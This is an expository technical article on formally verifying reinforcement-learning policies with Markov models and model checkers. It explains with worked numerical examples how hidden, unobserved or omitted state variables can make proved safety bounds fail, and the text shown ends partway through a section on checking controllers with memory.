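# When hidden state breaks formal guarantees about a learned policy's safety

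## What a proof about a learned policy assumes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make sequences of decisions. The program acts in an environment (usually a simulated one), receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network. Engineers have trained such policies to fly drones, drive cars, plan repairs and recommend doses in intensive care.

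A policy trained to maximise average reward can score well and still crash occasionally, so a high reward does not make it safe. Formal verification uses a mathematical model of the environment to compute the probability that a specified unsafe event occurs when the policy is in control. If that probability is below an agreed limit, the engineer has a proved bound on the event's probability. This guarantee is valid under the model's stated assumptions.

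The most troublesome assumption is that the model's state contains everything that affects what happens next. Real environments often have hidden state, meaning variables that affect what happens next but that the policy, the model or both lack. A proof can then be correct even though its bound is false for the deployed machine.

### States, policies and safety properties

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Knowing all the earlier states as well would not change them (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable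 stochastic domains*).

In a recent example from civil engineering, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models the upkeep of three road bridges as an MDP. A state records each bridge's condition on the American inspection scale, from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), together with the money left in a four-year budget and the current year. An action chooses one of four measures for each bridge, from doing nothing to replacing it. Each year, a bridge that gets no maintenance either keeps its rating or drops one point, and a drop is more likely for a bridge in worse condition. Gross made up many of these probabilities, so the results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about any real bridge.

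A policy for an MDP may be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a policy with memory may also use earlier states and actions.

Most safety questions about a policy are about a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states. For example, an engineer marks some states as crashes and requires that the probability of ever crashing be at most 0.01. In the logic that verification tools use, this is written P≤0.01(◇ crash), where ◇ means "eventually". Gross's requirement was P≤0.05(◇ failed), meaning that the probability of any of the three bridges failing over twenty years must not exceed 5%. A rule with a time limit, such as "deliver the package within thirty minutes", also fits this format, because the engineer can add a clock to the state and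 mark as unsafe every state in which the time has run out.

### How to verify a trained network

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Fixing a policy settles that choice and reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them. COOL-MC, the tool Gross's paper is named after, builds this chain as follows.

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Feed the state to the network and read off the action.
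3. Look up in the MDP every state that can follow, and add those states and their probabilities to the chain.
4. Repeat from step 2 for each added state that was not in the chain before. Stop when nothing new appears.
5. Compute the probability that the chain ever reaches an unsafe state.

In the last step, Storm, an open-source model checker, computes the probability x(s) of eventually reaching an unsafe state from each state s. It does this by solving a system of equations with one unknown, x(s), per state. The value of x(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state. For every other state, x(s) is the average of the successors' values, weighted by the probability of moving to each one.

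*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a companion paper, explains the modelling language with a toy model of a patient who passes through at most four states. At the start, treatment A leads to recovery with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the intermediate state, treatment A leads to recovery with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2. If the network outputs A both times, the probability of death is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If it outputs B first and then A, the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Only the first policy would meet a limit of 0.15 on the probability of death.

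For a stochastic policy, each transition probability must also include the probability that the network picks the action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example in which "up" leads from one position to the next with probability 0.2 and the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3. "Up" therefore contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the probability of that transition in the chain, and the tool adds up these products over all actions. Leaving out the less likely actions can make the result badly wrong. In a climbing game, an older method that followed only the network's most probable action gave a collision probability of 0, while the full calculation gave 1.

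The procedure is practical because it only queries the network, so the number of layers and neurons does not matter, and because it visits only states that the policy can reach. For the bridges, the chain had 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the whole MDP, and the check took less than a minute. The failure probability was 0.0355, which meets the five-percent requirement, although the best possible policy would have achieved zero.

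Gross and Spieker state that their method requires the Markov property of both the environment and the policy. The environment's future must depend only on the current state and action, and the policy must have no memory. Step 4 relies on this condition when it skips any state that is already in the chain. A run that reaches a bridge rating of 6 through slow wear and a run that reaches it after a flood merge into one state, and the chain gives them the same future from then on. If the two bridges would deteriorate at different rates, merging the states is an error that no later step can correct. The software described in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) treats two states as the same whenever a user-written equality test returns a match, so the user must make sure the test compares all the information that distinguishes one state from another.

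### When the policy does not observe the state

Some models explicitly represent the policy's lack of information. One is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which is an MDP whose state is hidden from the policy. After each action, the policy receives an observation. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. An observation-based policy chooses its actions using only the observations and actions so far.

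A policy can fail when several states produce the same observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that leaves an office to reach a printer and is likely to end up in one of two places. Both look like "hall", but they require different moves. A deterministic policy that reacts only to the current observation makes the same move in both, so its expected time to reach the printer is infinite. A policy that goes east with probability of about 0.6 and west otherwise eventually reaches it. A policy with memory does better still, because the robot's route can reveal which hall it is in.

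The important case for safety is aliasing, in which two or more states that differ in danger produce the same observation. Suppose the toy patient's intermediate state lumps together two kinds of patient whom the medical record does not distinguish. Three quarters of them die with probability 0.05 and one quarter with probability 0.65. The average is 0.2, as in the model, so the proved overall probability of death, 0.14, is correct. If the same policy is used at a hospital where the two kinds arrive in equal numbers, the average becomes 0.35 and the overall probability of death rises to 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245. The limit of 0.15 no longer holds there, although the original calculation is still valid for the original model.

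The mixture can shift even if the hospital stays the same. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out that when someone treats observations as states, the transition probabilities between them depend on the policy. An engineer who verifies a new policy against statistics gathered under an old one may therefore be using probabilities that the new policy changes.

Hidden state does not always hurt performance, however. Volk and colleagues use a cooperative children's game, Orchard, in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. When the players cannot see how much fruit is left on the trees, their best chance of winning is 0.631, the same as with a full view, because they can count what they have picked. If somebody secretly removes fruit before the game, players can no longer work out what is left by counting. The best chance is then 0.666 for a player who sees the trees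 and 0.660 for one who does not. The size of the loss depends on how much the hidden variable affects the right choice and how much of it a player can infer from the past.

### History as hidden memory

A history-dependent environment also breaks the Markov property, because its next observation depends on earlier events as well as on the current observation and action. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes such processes from POMDPs, in which a Markov state exists but the agent receives only a noisy signal of it. The distinction is useful for designing a learning algorithm, but it matters less for a safety proof, since one can rewrite a history-dependent process as one with a hidden state.

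The process can be written as a POMDP whose hidden state is the history h, the complete list of observations and actions so far. Given h and the next action a, the process fixes the probability of each next observation o. The new state is h with a and o appended. Its probability depends only on the old state and the action, so the rewritten process is Markov. The policy receives only the last entry of h. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves the converse, that every POMDP defines a transducer, a process that uses an internal state to turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of observations.

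The trick makes the model larger because the list grows at every step. Unless the task has a fixed length, the rewritten model has infinitely many states, and the five-step procedure for verifying a trained network would never finish. The trick becomes practical when a short summary of the past is enough. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated controller has an extra action, "hold", that repeats a stored earlier command. The observation leaves out the stored command, so the policy can choose "hold" at two moments that look identical and the machine can do different things. Adding the stored command to the state fully repairs the model. With five possible commands, this increases the number of states by at most a factor of five. One version also limits how often "hold" may occur in a row, so its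 state needs a counter as well.

When nobody knows which part of the past matters, a common remedy is to store a window of recent observations and actions. The number of possible windows grows exponentially with the window's length. With ten observations and four actions, the last five pairs have 40⁵ possible values, about 102 million. Gross recommends the same kind of extension for treatment policies that depend on a patient's history, and notes that it increases the number of states and transitions. His sepsis model already includes some history, the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. This was the most important of the trained network's 47 inputs in 93.4% of states.

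The rewriting proves that a suitable hidden state exists but does not identify it. An engineer who does not know that the past matters has no reason to look for that state.

### Belief

A policy with memory needs some way to condense its past. In a POMDP, it can do this exactly by tracking the belief, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history of actions and observations. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra show that if the belief is computed correctly, no further detail about the past would improve the estimate of the current state. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs, though that MDP has infinitely many states and tools can usually only approximate it.

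Bayes' rule gives the update. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the new observation, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action led to s′, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by O weights this probability by how likely the observation is in s′. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

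The same authors give an example of a robot in a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different from the other cells, which look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way. If the robot runs into a wall, it stays where it is. At first, it is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It then moves east and does not observe the goal.

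| Cell | Belief before | Prediction after moving east | Belief after not observing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The robot can be in cell 1 after the move only if the move failed, either from cell 1, where the wall stopped it, or from cell 2. The predicted probability of cell 1 is therefore 0.1 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.067. The robot doesn't observe the goal, which rules out cell 3. The predictions for the other cells add up to 0.667, so the updated probability of cell 1 is 0.067 / 0.667 = 0.1. After a second move east, again without observing the goal, the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736 for cells 1 to 4.

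These numbers are accurate only if T and O are. Suppose the wheels slip and a move succeeds only half the time. The same calculation with 0.5 in place of 0.9 gives 0.5 for cell 1 and 0.25 each for cells 2 and 4. The robot therefore assigns cell 1 a probability of 0.1 when the correct value is 0.5, which matters a great deal if cell 1 is next to a staircase. The robot can't detect the error from this observation, because the probability of not observing the goal on this move is two thirds under both success rates. The error doesn't change the belief support, the set of states with probability above zero, which is still cells 1, 2 and 4.

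### Shields and three faults

Engineers can verify a finished policy, but they can also intervene while it runs. One way is to use a shield, a component that blocks actions that could violate safety according to its model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) in *Communications of the ACM*, stresses that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model".

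Shields and verified policies thus share a weakness, but a variable can undermine their safety guarantees in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. Corrosion inside a bridge can illustrate all three.

Suppose first that the model contains the corrosion but the policy does not observe it. The corrosion is then an unobserved variable, as in a POMDP. A proof about a finished memoryless policy can still hold. In step 2 of the procedure, the tool gives the network the observation instead of the state, but the chain still runs over the true states, so the result remains exact for the model. Gross did something similar when he reduced one bridge's rating to three coarse classes before passing it to the network, and the failure probability changed only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. However, an unobserved variable makes it harder to find a good policy, and it disables any shield that needs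 to know the exact state.

A different fault, the misreported variable, arises when the policy receives a wrong value for the corrosion. A proof can allow for this if the engineer has a perception model, which gives the probability that a sensor or neural network reports each observation in each true state. To test whether the policy neglects maintenance near the end of the planning period, Gross altered the year input so that the network always received one of the final four years. The failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754, above the five-percent limit. He could compute that figure because he had designed the error himself. Real inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points, and Gross writes that data for modelling their errors are rarely available, so he assumed that the ratings were faithful. Similarly, a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked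 "collision", but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that it cannot ensure that a camera system classifies an object correctly.

The missing variable is the worst of the three. The bridge MDP, for example, has no variable for corrosion. It represents each bridge by a single rating, so a sound bridge and a corroded one with equal ratings are the same state. No query to the model checker can expose the omission, because every query covers only the states in the model. The sepsis model carries a similar risk. It sorts about 17,000 patient records into 716 clusters, and the records reflect hospital practice between 2001 and 2012. Gross warns that policies verified on it may not transfer to real clinics.

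An engineer who suspects a missing variable can replace each transition probability with an interval wide enough to cover the variable's possible effects, and then prove a bound for the worst case. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, describe such models as a way to separate chance within the environment from ignorance about it. The bound holds if the intervals are wide enough, but it weakens quickly as they grow. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die in the Orchard game vary from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6, the winning probability that the players can guarantee fell from 0.631 to 0.432. Intervals also don't add states to the model, so if corrosion opens a path to collapse that the model does not contain, widening the intervals will not add it.

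## Which guarantees survive hidden state and which do not

Hidden state affects a proof differently depending on whether the model contains the hidden variable and whether the proved statement is about every policy, at least one policy or one particular policy. Four combinations of these conditions matter in practice.

| What the engineer proved | The model | What follows for a policy that cannot see the variable |
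|---|---|---|
| No policy exceeds the risk limit | Contains the variable | The bound holds, but it may be far too pessimistic |
| Some policy meets the limit | Contains the variable | Perhaps no observation-based policy meets it |
| One given policy meets the limit | Has observations as its states | The true risk may be higher or lower than the computed one |
| Any of these | Lacks the variable | Nothing |

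In a fifth combination, the model contains the variable and the engineer checks one finished memoryless policy over the true states. The result is then exact for that model, as it was for Gross's bridge policy with coarse ratings.

### Bounds that cover every policy

Let Σ be the set of all policies of an MDP, including those that use the full state, remember the past or choose at random. Let Σ_obs be the set of observation-based policies. Every member of Σ_obs also belongs to Σ, because a policy that may use the whole state is free to ignore most of it. The worst case over the smaller set therefore cannot exceed the worst case over the larger one:

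sup over Σ_obs of Pr(◇ bad) ≤ sup over Σ of Pr(◇ bad)

Here "sup" is the smallest number that no policy in the set exceeds. If a model checker shows that the right-hand side is at most 0.01, then so is the left-hand side. The argument doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it holds for a badly trained network and even for one an attacker controls.

The guarantee also covers misreported variables. A policy that acts on a wrong reading still chooses some action in each state. If the error is random and its probabilities depend only on the state and the past, the policy behaves like a randomized policy that sees the true state, and Σ contains such policies. The guarantee does not cover inputs that carry information about events the model treats as chance. Suppose the model draws each gust of wind at random, but the real drone receives a gust forecast. A bad policy could then time its moves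 to the gusts, which no policy in Σ can do.

This guarantee is pessimistic. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a POMDP of nine states and five observations. A policy that sees the state can reach the target with probability 1 by taking action *a* in states s₃ and s₆ and action *b* everywhere else. No observation-based policy can copy it, because s₃ looks the same as s₄, and s₆ looks the same as s₅ and the initial state s₀. The best memoryless observation-based policy always takes *a* and succeeds with probability 37/64, about 0.578. A policy that takes *b* on the first step and then chooses by the current observation succeeds with probability about 0.639, and it only needs to remember whether the first step is over. Some observation-based policy achieves 0.65, but none achieves 0.7. (The paper prints the 0.639 value as 23/26,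 about 0.885, which must be a misprint because it exceeds 0.7.)

Suppose the target is a crash and its probability must not exceed 0.7. Every observation-based policy meets this limit, but a check over all policies returns a maximum of 1, so it cannot show that they do. The gap can be much wider when the hidden variable is a secret. In Crypt, a security-protocol benchmark, Bork and colleagues computed a maximum probability of 1 for policies with access to the full state and 0.33 for observation-based policies. In Nrp, another such benchmark, the values were 1 and 0.12.

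Applying the inequality midway through a run removes some of this pessimism. If the belief b is correct, the worst case from that point on is at most the b-weighted average of the worst cases from the individual states. For example, if the belief gives probability 0.9 to a state whose worst case is 0.01 and 0.1 to a state whose worst case is 0.5, the bound is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. Bork and colleagues use this bound to stop exploring beliefs that matter little.

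A shield's proof usually covers every policy that picks from the actions the shield permits in each state. The proof therefore still holds when the policy has poor sensors, as long as the shield itself receives the true state. If both use the same faulty camera, the shield may permit an action that the proof excluded, in which case the proof no longer covers the combined system.

### Proofs that a safe policy exists

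If the target in the same example is instead a destination that a delivery robot should reach, the check on the MDP shows that some policy always reaches it. This is badly misleading for a robot that relies on observations, because none of its policies reaches the destination with probability 0.7 or more. The result doesn't carry over to Σ_obs, even though Σ_obs is a subset of Σ, because the best policy in Σ may lie outside Σ_obs.

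One such result is that the best possible bridge policy has zero probability of failure. This does not guarantee safety for an agency whose ratings are inexact.

Planning benchmarks indicate the size of the loss. In Refuel, a vehicle that cannot observe its own position must reach a target without running out of energy. The best probability of success is 0.98 with full view of the state and 0.67 without it, and in a larger version it is 0.99 with full view and at most 0.58 without. In Drone, an aircraft must avoid a moving obstacle that it sees only within a limited radius. The best probability of success with full view is again 0.98. The best observation-based policy achieves between 0.84 and 0.96 with 384 possible observations and between 0.96 and 0.97 with 761, so better sensing closes nearly the whole gap. Hidden state can also raise costs. In one version of Rocks, where a robot incurs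 a cost to find out which rocks are worth collecting, the minimum expected cost is 16.5 with full view and 20 without.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show that the loss can grow without limit even when the policy confuses only two states. In their example, action A always leads to state 1a and action B to state 1b. An action that changes the state earns a reward of R, and one that leaves it unchanged earns −R. A policy that sees the state can earn R at every step. Both states produce the same observation, so a deterministic memoryless policy must repeat one action forever, and at best it earns R once and then −R at every later step. Choosing between A and B by coin toss gives an average reward of zero. Alternating between them earns −R at most once, at the first step, and R from then on, but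 the policy must remember its last action.

The payoffs in the example can be arbitrarily large, while a probability of failure cannot exceed 1. For safety, the example shows that the number of hidden variables, or of states that a policy confuses, does not indicate how much damage they do. Singh and colleagues state that there is no basis for hoping that performance degrades gracefully as a problem becomes less Markovian.

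An engineer can still prove that a safe observation-based policy exists by producing one and checking it on the model with the true states. Bork and colleagues obtain lower bounds this way, by guessing some observation-based policies, evaluating them and keeping the best value. Failure to find a good policy proves little, because deciding whether one exists is undecidable in general. Impossibility results carry over from the MDP, so if no policy with access to the true state can push the failure probability below 0.02, no observation-based policy can either.

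### Models built from observations

Engineers often have no model of the true states, so they use logs of observations and actions to estimate transition probabilities, counting how often one observation followed another. The resulting MDP treats each observation as a state. Checking a fixed policy on this model can overestimate or underestimate the policy's safety.

Suppose an automated vehicle's brakes have a hidden fault in 10% of episodes. The fault lasts the whole episode and makes every braking attempt fail, while brakes without the fault always work. The policy tries the brakes up to three times and crashes if all three attempts fail, so the true crash probability is 0.1.

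Suppose the logs contain only single attempts, of which 10% failed. The model has no memory of earlier attempts, so it treats three attempts as independent and predicts that all three will fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The true probability is 0.1, which is 100 times higher.

Collecting data from the policy's own runs still leaves the estimate too low. In 100 such episodes, 90 sound vehicles make one successful attempt each, and 10 faulty ones make three failed attempts each. That gives 30 failures in 120 attempts, a rate of 0.25, so the model predicts a crash probability of 0.25³ ≈ 0.016, which is too low by a factor of six. The error would be larger for a policy with ten attempts. The logged failure rate would rise to 0.53, but the predicted crash probability would fall to about 0.0016, while the true probability would remain 0.1. Adding one bit to the state to record whether an attempt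 has already failed corrects the estimate. The model then gives a failure probability of 0.1 for the first attempt and 1 for each later one, and the product is 0.1.

The opposite error arises when a single failure is enough for disaster. Suppose 10% of episodes have a hazard of 0.2 per step for ten steps, and the others have none. The average hazard on the first step is 0.02. A model that uses this rate throughout predicts a failure probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, about twice the true value of 0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.09.

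Both errors come from replacing a varying failure probability with its average. Let p be the failure probability per attempt or step, which differs between episodes but stays constant within each. The true probability of three failures in a row is the average of p³, while the model computes the cube of the average p. The true probability of surviving ten steps is the average of (1 − p)¹⁰, while the model computes the tenth power of the average survival rate. Both functions curve upward, so the true value is at least as large as the model's. The model therefore tends to be too optimistic about backup systems, because it underestimates repeated failure, and too pessimistic about long exposure to a rare hazard, because it underestimates survival. Many machines have backup systems and also face long exposure, and for these nobody can tell whether the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic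 overall without knowing more about the hidden variable.

### How the data-gathering policy enters the estimates

For an observation X, an action a and a next observation X′, the estimated transition probability approaches

T̂(X′ | X, a) = Σₛ w(s | X, a) × Pr(X′ | s, a)

The sum runs over the hidden states s that produce X. Among the cases where the data-gathering policy saw X and took a, the weight w(s | X, a) is the share in which the system was in s. Pr(X′ | s, a) depends only on the environment, but the weights also depend on the policy. In the brake example, the same brakes give two different estimates, both accurate averages, because the faulty state has weight 0.1 when each vehicle tries once and 0.25 when it retries.

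Singh and colleagues proved that these weights affect the values learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. In an MDP, Q-learning converges to the same values whatever policy gathers the data, provided that policy keeps trying every action in every state. With observations in place of states, and a fixed data-gathering policy, it converges to the solution of a system of equations that contains the weights. Singh and colleagues add that no algorithm for POMDPs can be independent of the data-gathering policy in the way Q-learning is in MDPs.

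They also give an example in which two observations both lead to a third without any immediate payoff. A payoff of 2 reliably follows a step later after one of them, but not after the other. TD(0), an algorithm that learns from single steps, assigns the two observations the same value because both lead to the same third observation. Similarly, a learned estimate of danger would be the same for two roads that pass through junctions that look alike, even if one of the roads is icy further on.

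A model that looks back a fixed number of steps cannot always recover the difference between merged states. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-state MDP with deterministic transitions, in which two of the states are merged into one, z_B. If the agent acts at random, it occupies the two equally often, and in the merged model action a₀ leads from z_B to another state, z_A, with probability 0.5. If the agent is known to have just come from z_A by action a₁, the probability is 1. The agent can then repeat a₁ more times than the window holds, and the outcome of a later a₀ still depends on where the agent came from before those repetitions.

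*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the weights can be chosen freely, so one MDP and one way of merging its states can produce many merged models. A model checker gives an exact answer for whichever model the engineer supplies.

Larger samples don't remove the problem, and hidden state also makes the usual confidence statements unreliable. In *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) start from a standard inequality for independent samples. It implies that, with two possible outcomes, 1,000 samples place each estimated probability within 0.05 of the truth with at least 98.6% confidence. They then show by counterexample that samples from merged states need not be independent, because one outcome can reveal which hidden state the system is in and so change the probability of the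 next. The brake data aren't independent either, because the 30 failed attempts come from only ten faulty vehicles.

Starre and colleagues replace the inequality with one for martingales, a class of random processes that allows such dependence. This guarantees that the estimate is close to the weighted average T̂ for the weights that occurred. But even a precise estimate of 0.25 yields the wrong crash probability for the brakes.

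### When merging states is harmless

Merging situations does no damage if they have the same future. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines a safe summary of the past as a function α from histories to a finite set of states such that, whenever α(h₁) = α(h₂), h₁ and h₂ give the same probabilities for the next observation and reward, for every action. A near-optimal policy for the smaller model is then equally near-optimal for the original process. In the brake example, merging "no attempt yet" with "one failed attempt" violates this condition, because the next attempt fails with probability 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. A safety proof also requires that the merged situations are either all classed as unsafe or all classed as safe.

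Exact equality is rare in measured data, so engineers settle for states that are nearly alike. This is risky because small differences between neighbouring states can add up to a large one. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a row of states in which the probability of moving to a state x differs by only 1/n between neighbours, yet is 0 for the first state and 1 for the last. A clustering method that joins neighbours could put them all in one cluster. Every pair of members in a cluster therefore has to be similar, which is worth checking in models such as the sepsis MDP, whose states are clusters of patient records.

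### How a small error grows

Suppose that after every possible history, and for every action, the model's probability for any set of next observations differs from the real probability by at most ε. The error in the probability of an unsafe event within H steps is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

If the model and the real system run side by side under the same policy, we can coordinate their random draws so that, as long as their observations have matched so far, the next ones match with probability at least 1 − ε. The observations then match for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. When they do, either both runs are safe or both are unsafe, so the model's probability of an unsafe run differs from the real system's by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

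Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the bound for Markov chains with finitely or infinitely many states and showed that it is the tightest possible without further assumptions. It is attained in a simple case where the modeled system stays in a safe state forever, but the real system enters an unsafe state with probability ε at each step. After H steps, the failure probability is 0 in the model and 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ in reality.

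The bound is useful only when ε is very small, even over short periods. Gross's bridge policy met its five-percent limit with a margin of 0.0145. Over twenty yearly steps, the bound guarantees that the policy stays within that limit only if ε is at most about 0.00073. Gross's transition probabilities are made up, so we can't assume they are that accurate. For a machine that takes 10,000 steps, the bound allows an error of 0.63 even when ε is 0.0001.

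With no time limit, there may be no guarantee at all. In the slipping system, the probability of ever failing is 0 in the model and 1 in reality, however small ε is. Spork and colleagues give a similar example and show how to recover a bound, based on a theorem by Haesaert and colleagues. Suppose the model and the real system agree on which states make the target unreachable, and let N be the number of steps until a run reaches either the target or one of those states. The error is then at most ε times the expected value of N. If a task ends after 50 steps on average, the error is at most 50ε.

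In reinforcement learning, the counterpart for rewards is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the error in a policy's discounted reward, a sum in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) found the original bound very loose for γ close to 1, because it adds a further share of misplaced probability at each step until the total exceeds 100%. The paper instead tracks the overlap between the two distributions, as the side-by-side argument does. If γ = 0.99, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the absolute errors in the transition probabilities add up to 0.03 in each state, the old bound on the error is 148.5, although no policy can collect more than 100. The new bound is about 60.

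Neither version can replace a bound on reachability. Discounting with γ = 0.99 gives a crash at step 500 a weight of only 0.0066. For this reason, Bork and colleagues call discounting inadequate for some safety analyses.

### Why an average error is not enough

The side-by-side argument needs ε to hold after every history, because the two runs must be likely to stay together whatever history they have reached. Lobel and Parr's version therefore requires its error limit to hold for all states and all policies. Engineers usually measure the average error on test data, which is a weaker check.

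In the brake example, suppose the logs cover 1,000 episodes with 100 failed first attempts, and only one driver in a hundred tries again after a failure. The logs then contain 1,001 attempts with 101 failures, a failure rate of about 0.101. This rate is almost exactly right for first attempts. It is wrong by 0.9 for second attempts, but the logs contain only one of those, so the average error is about 0.0018. Using this average as ε would add 3 × 0.0018 to the predicted crash probability of 0.001, giving an upper bound of 0.0064. The true crash probability is 0.1, because the policy under test makes a second attempt after every failure and so reaches histories that the logs hardly cover. With the correct ε of 0.9, the bound Hε is 2.7, which is valid but useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

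*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second form of the simulation lemma in which the error limit applies only on average over the collected data. The bound therefore needs an additional term for the divergence between the policy that gathered the data and the policy under evaluation. This term is small when the two policies are close, but it is likely to be large for a policy trained to do something new.

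This also reconciles the Hε bound with the warning by Singh and colleagues. The computed risk loses accuracy only gradually as ε grows, as long as ε is the largest error after any history. Hidden state is dangerous because it can make that largest error very large while the average error stays very small.

### Variables that the model lacks

When the model omits the variable, even a bound over every policy gives no protection. For example, an MDP for the brakes might assume that each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1. Every policy that persists for three attempts then has a crash probability of 0.001, and an engineer can prove this bound for all of them at once. Real vehicles still crash with probability 0.1. The inclusion argument does not help here because it compares two sets of policies within one MDP, and this MDP does not describe the real vehicle.

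For any model, any proof about it and any finite amount of data that fits it, there is an environment that fits the data equally well but has a failure probability of 1. This environment has a hidden switch that is off during data collection and turns on after deployment. While the switch is off, the environment behaves exactly as the model does. Once it is on, every action leads to the unsafe state. The proof cannot rule out this environment because it is only about the model.

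The engineer can't conclude anything about the real system without adding an assumption about the missing variable. One option is to assume a limit on the variable's effect after every history, which brings back the Hε bound. If corrosion raises a bridge's yearly chance of losing a rating point from 0.1 to 0.3, then ε is at least 0.2, and the bound allows an error of 0.99 over twenty years.

Another premise is that the variable may change transition probabilities but never makes a new transition possible. This helps only with proofs that the unsafe states are unreachable, meaning that no sequence of transitions in the model leads to them. Such a proof does not use the probabilities, so it survives any error in them, including errors that persist or depend on the past. Interlocks and physical barriers can sometimes justify the claim that unsafe states are unreachable. The bridge model cannot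 support that claim, because its failed state is reachable under neglect.

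## What can be computed when the state is hidden

Suppose the engineer has found the relevant hidden variables and built a POMDP that contains them, with accurate probabilities. A proof about this model would apply to the real machine, but a computer can't always produce one. Computers can routinely calculate a finished policy's risk, meaning the probability that it ever reaches an unsafe state, as long as the policy has finite memory. But no algorithm can, in general, compute or even approximate the highest risk of any observation-based policy.

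### Checking one policy with memory

A finite-state controller chooses its actions according to its memory, so a chain over the true states alone does not determine its next action. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) describes such a controller by a finite set of memory states, an initial memory state and two functions. One function picks an action for each memory state, and the other picks the next memory state from the current one, the observation and the action.

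To check the controller, the engineer pairs every state s of the POMDP with every memory state m. If the controller takes action a in m, the probability of moving from (s, m) to (s′, m′) is

T(s, a, s′) × Σₒ O(s′, a, o)

where the sum covers the observations o that switch the memory from m to m′. The pairs form an ordinary Markov chain, called the product of the policy and the model, and a tool such as Storm can compute its reachability probabilities in the usual way.

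For example, suppose a car's foot brake has a hidden fault in 10% of drives. A sound foot brake stops the car with probability 0.9 per attempt, and a faulty one never does. The handbrake stops the car with probability 0.8 per attempt, whether or not the foot brake is faulty. After a failed attempt, the car crashes with probability 0.5 and otherwise keeps rolling, so the controller can try again. The controller observes only whether the car is still rolling. It starts in memory state 0, where it uses the foot brake. If the car keeps rolling, the controller switches to memory state 1 and uses the handbrake from then on.

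| Foot brake, memory | Action | Stops | Crashes | Keeps rolling | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound, 0 | foot brake | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05, to (sound, 1) | 0.056 |
| faulty, 0 | foot brake | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50, to (faulty, 1) | 0.556 |
| sound, 1 | handbrake | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10, same pair | 0.111 |
| faulty, 1 | handbrake | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10, same pair | 0.111 |

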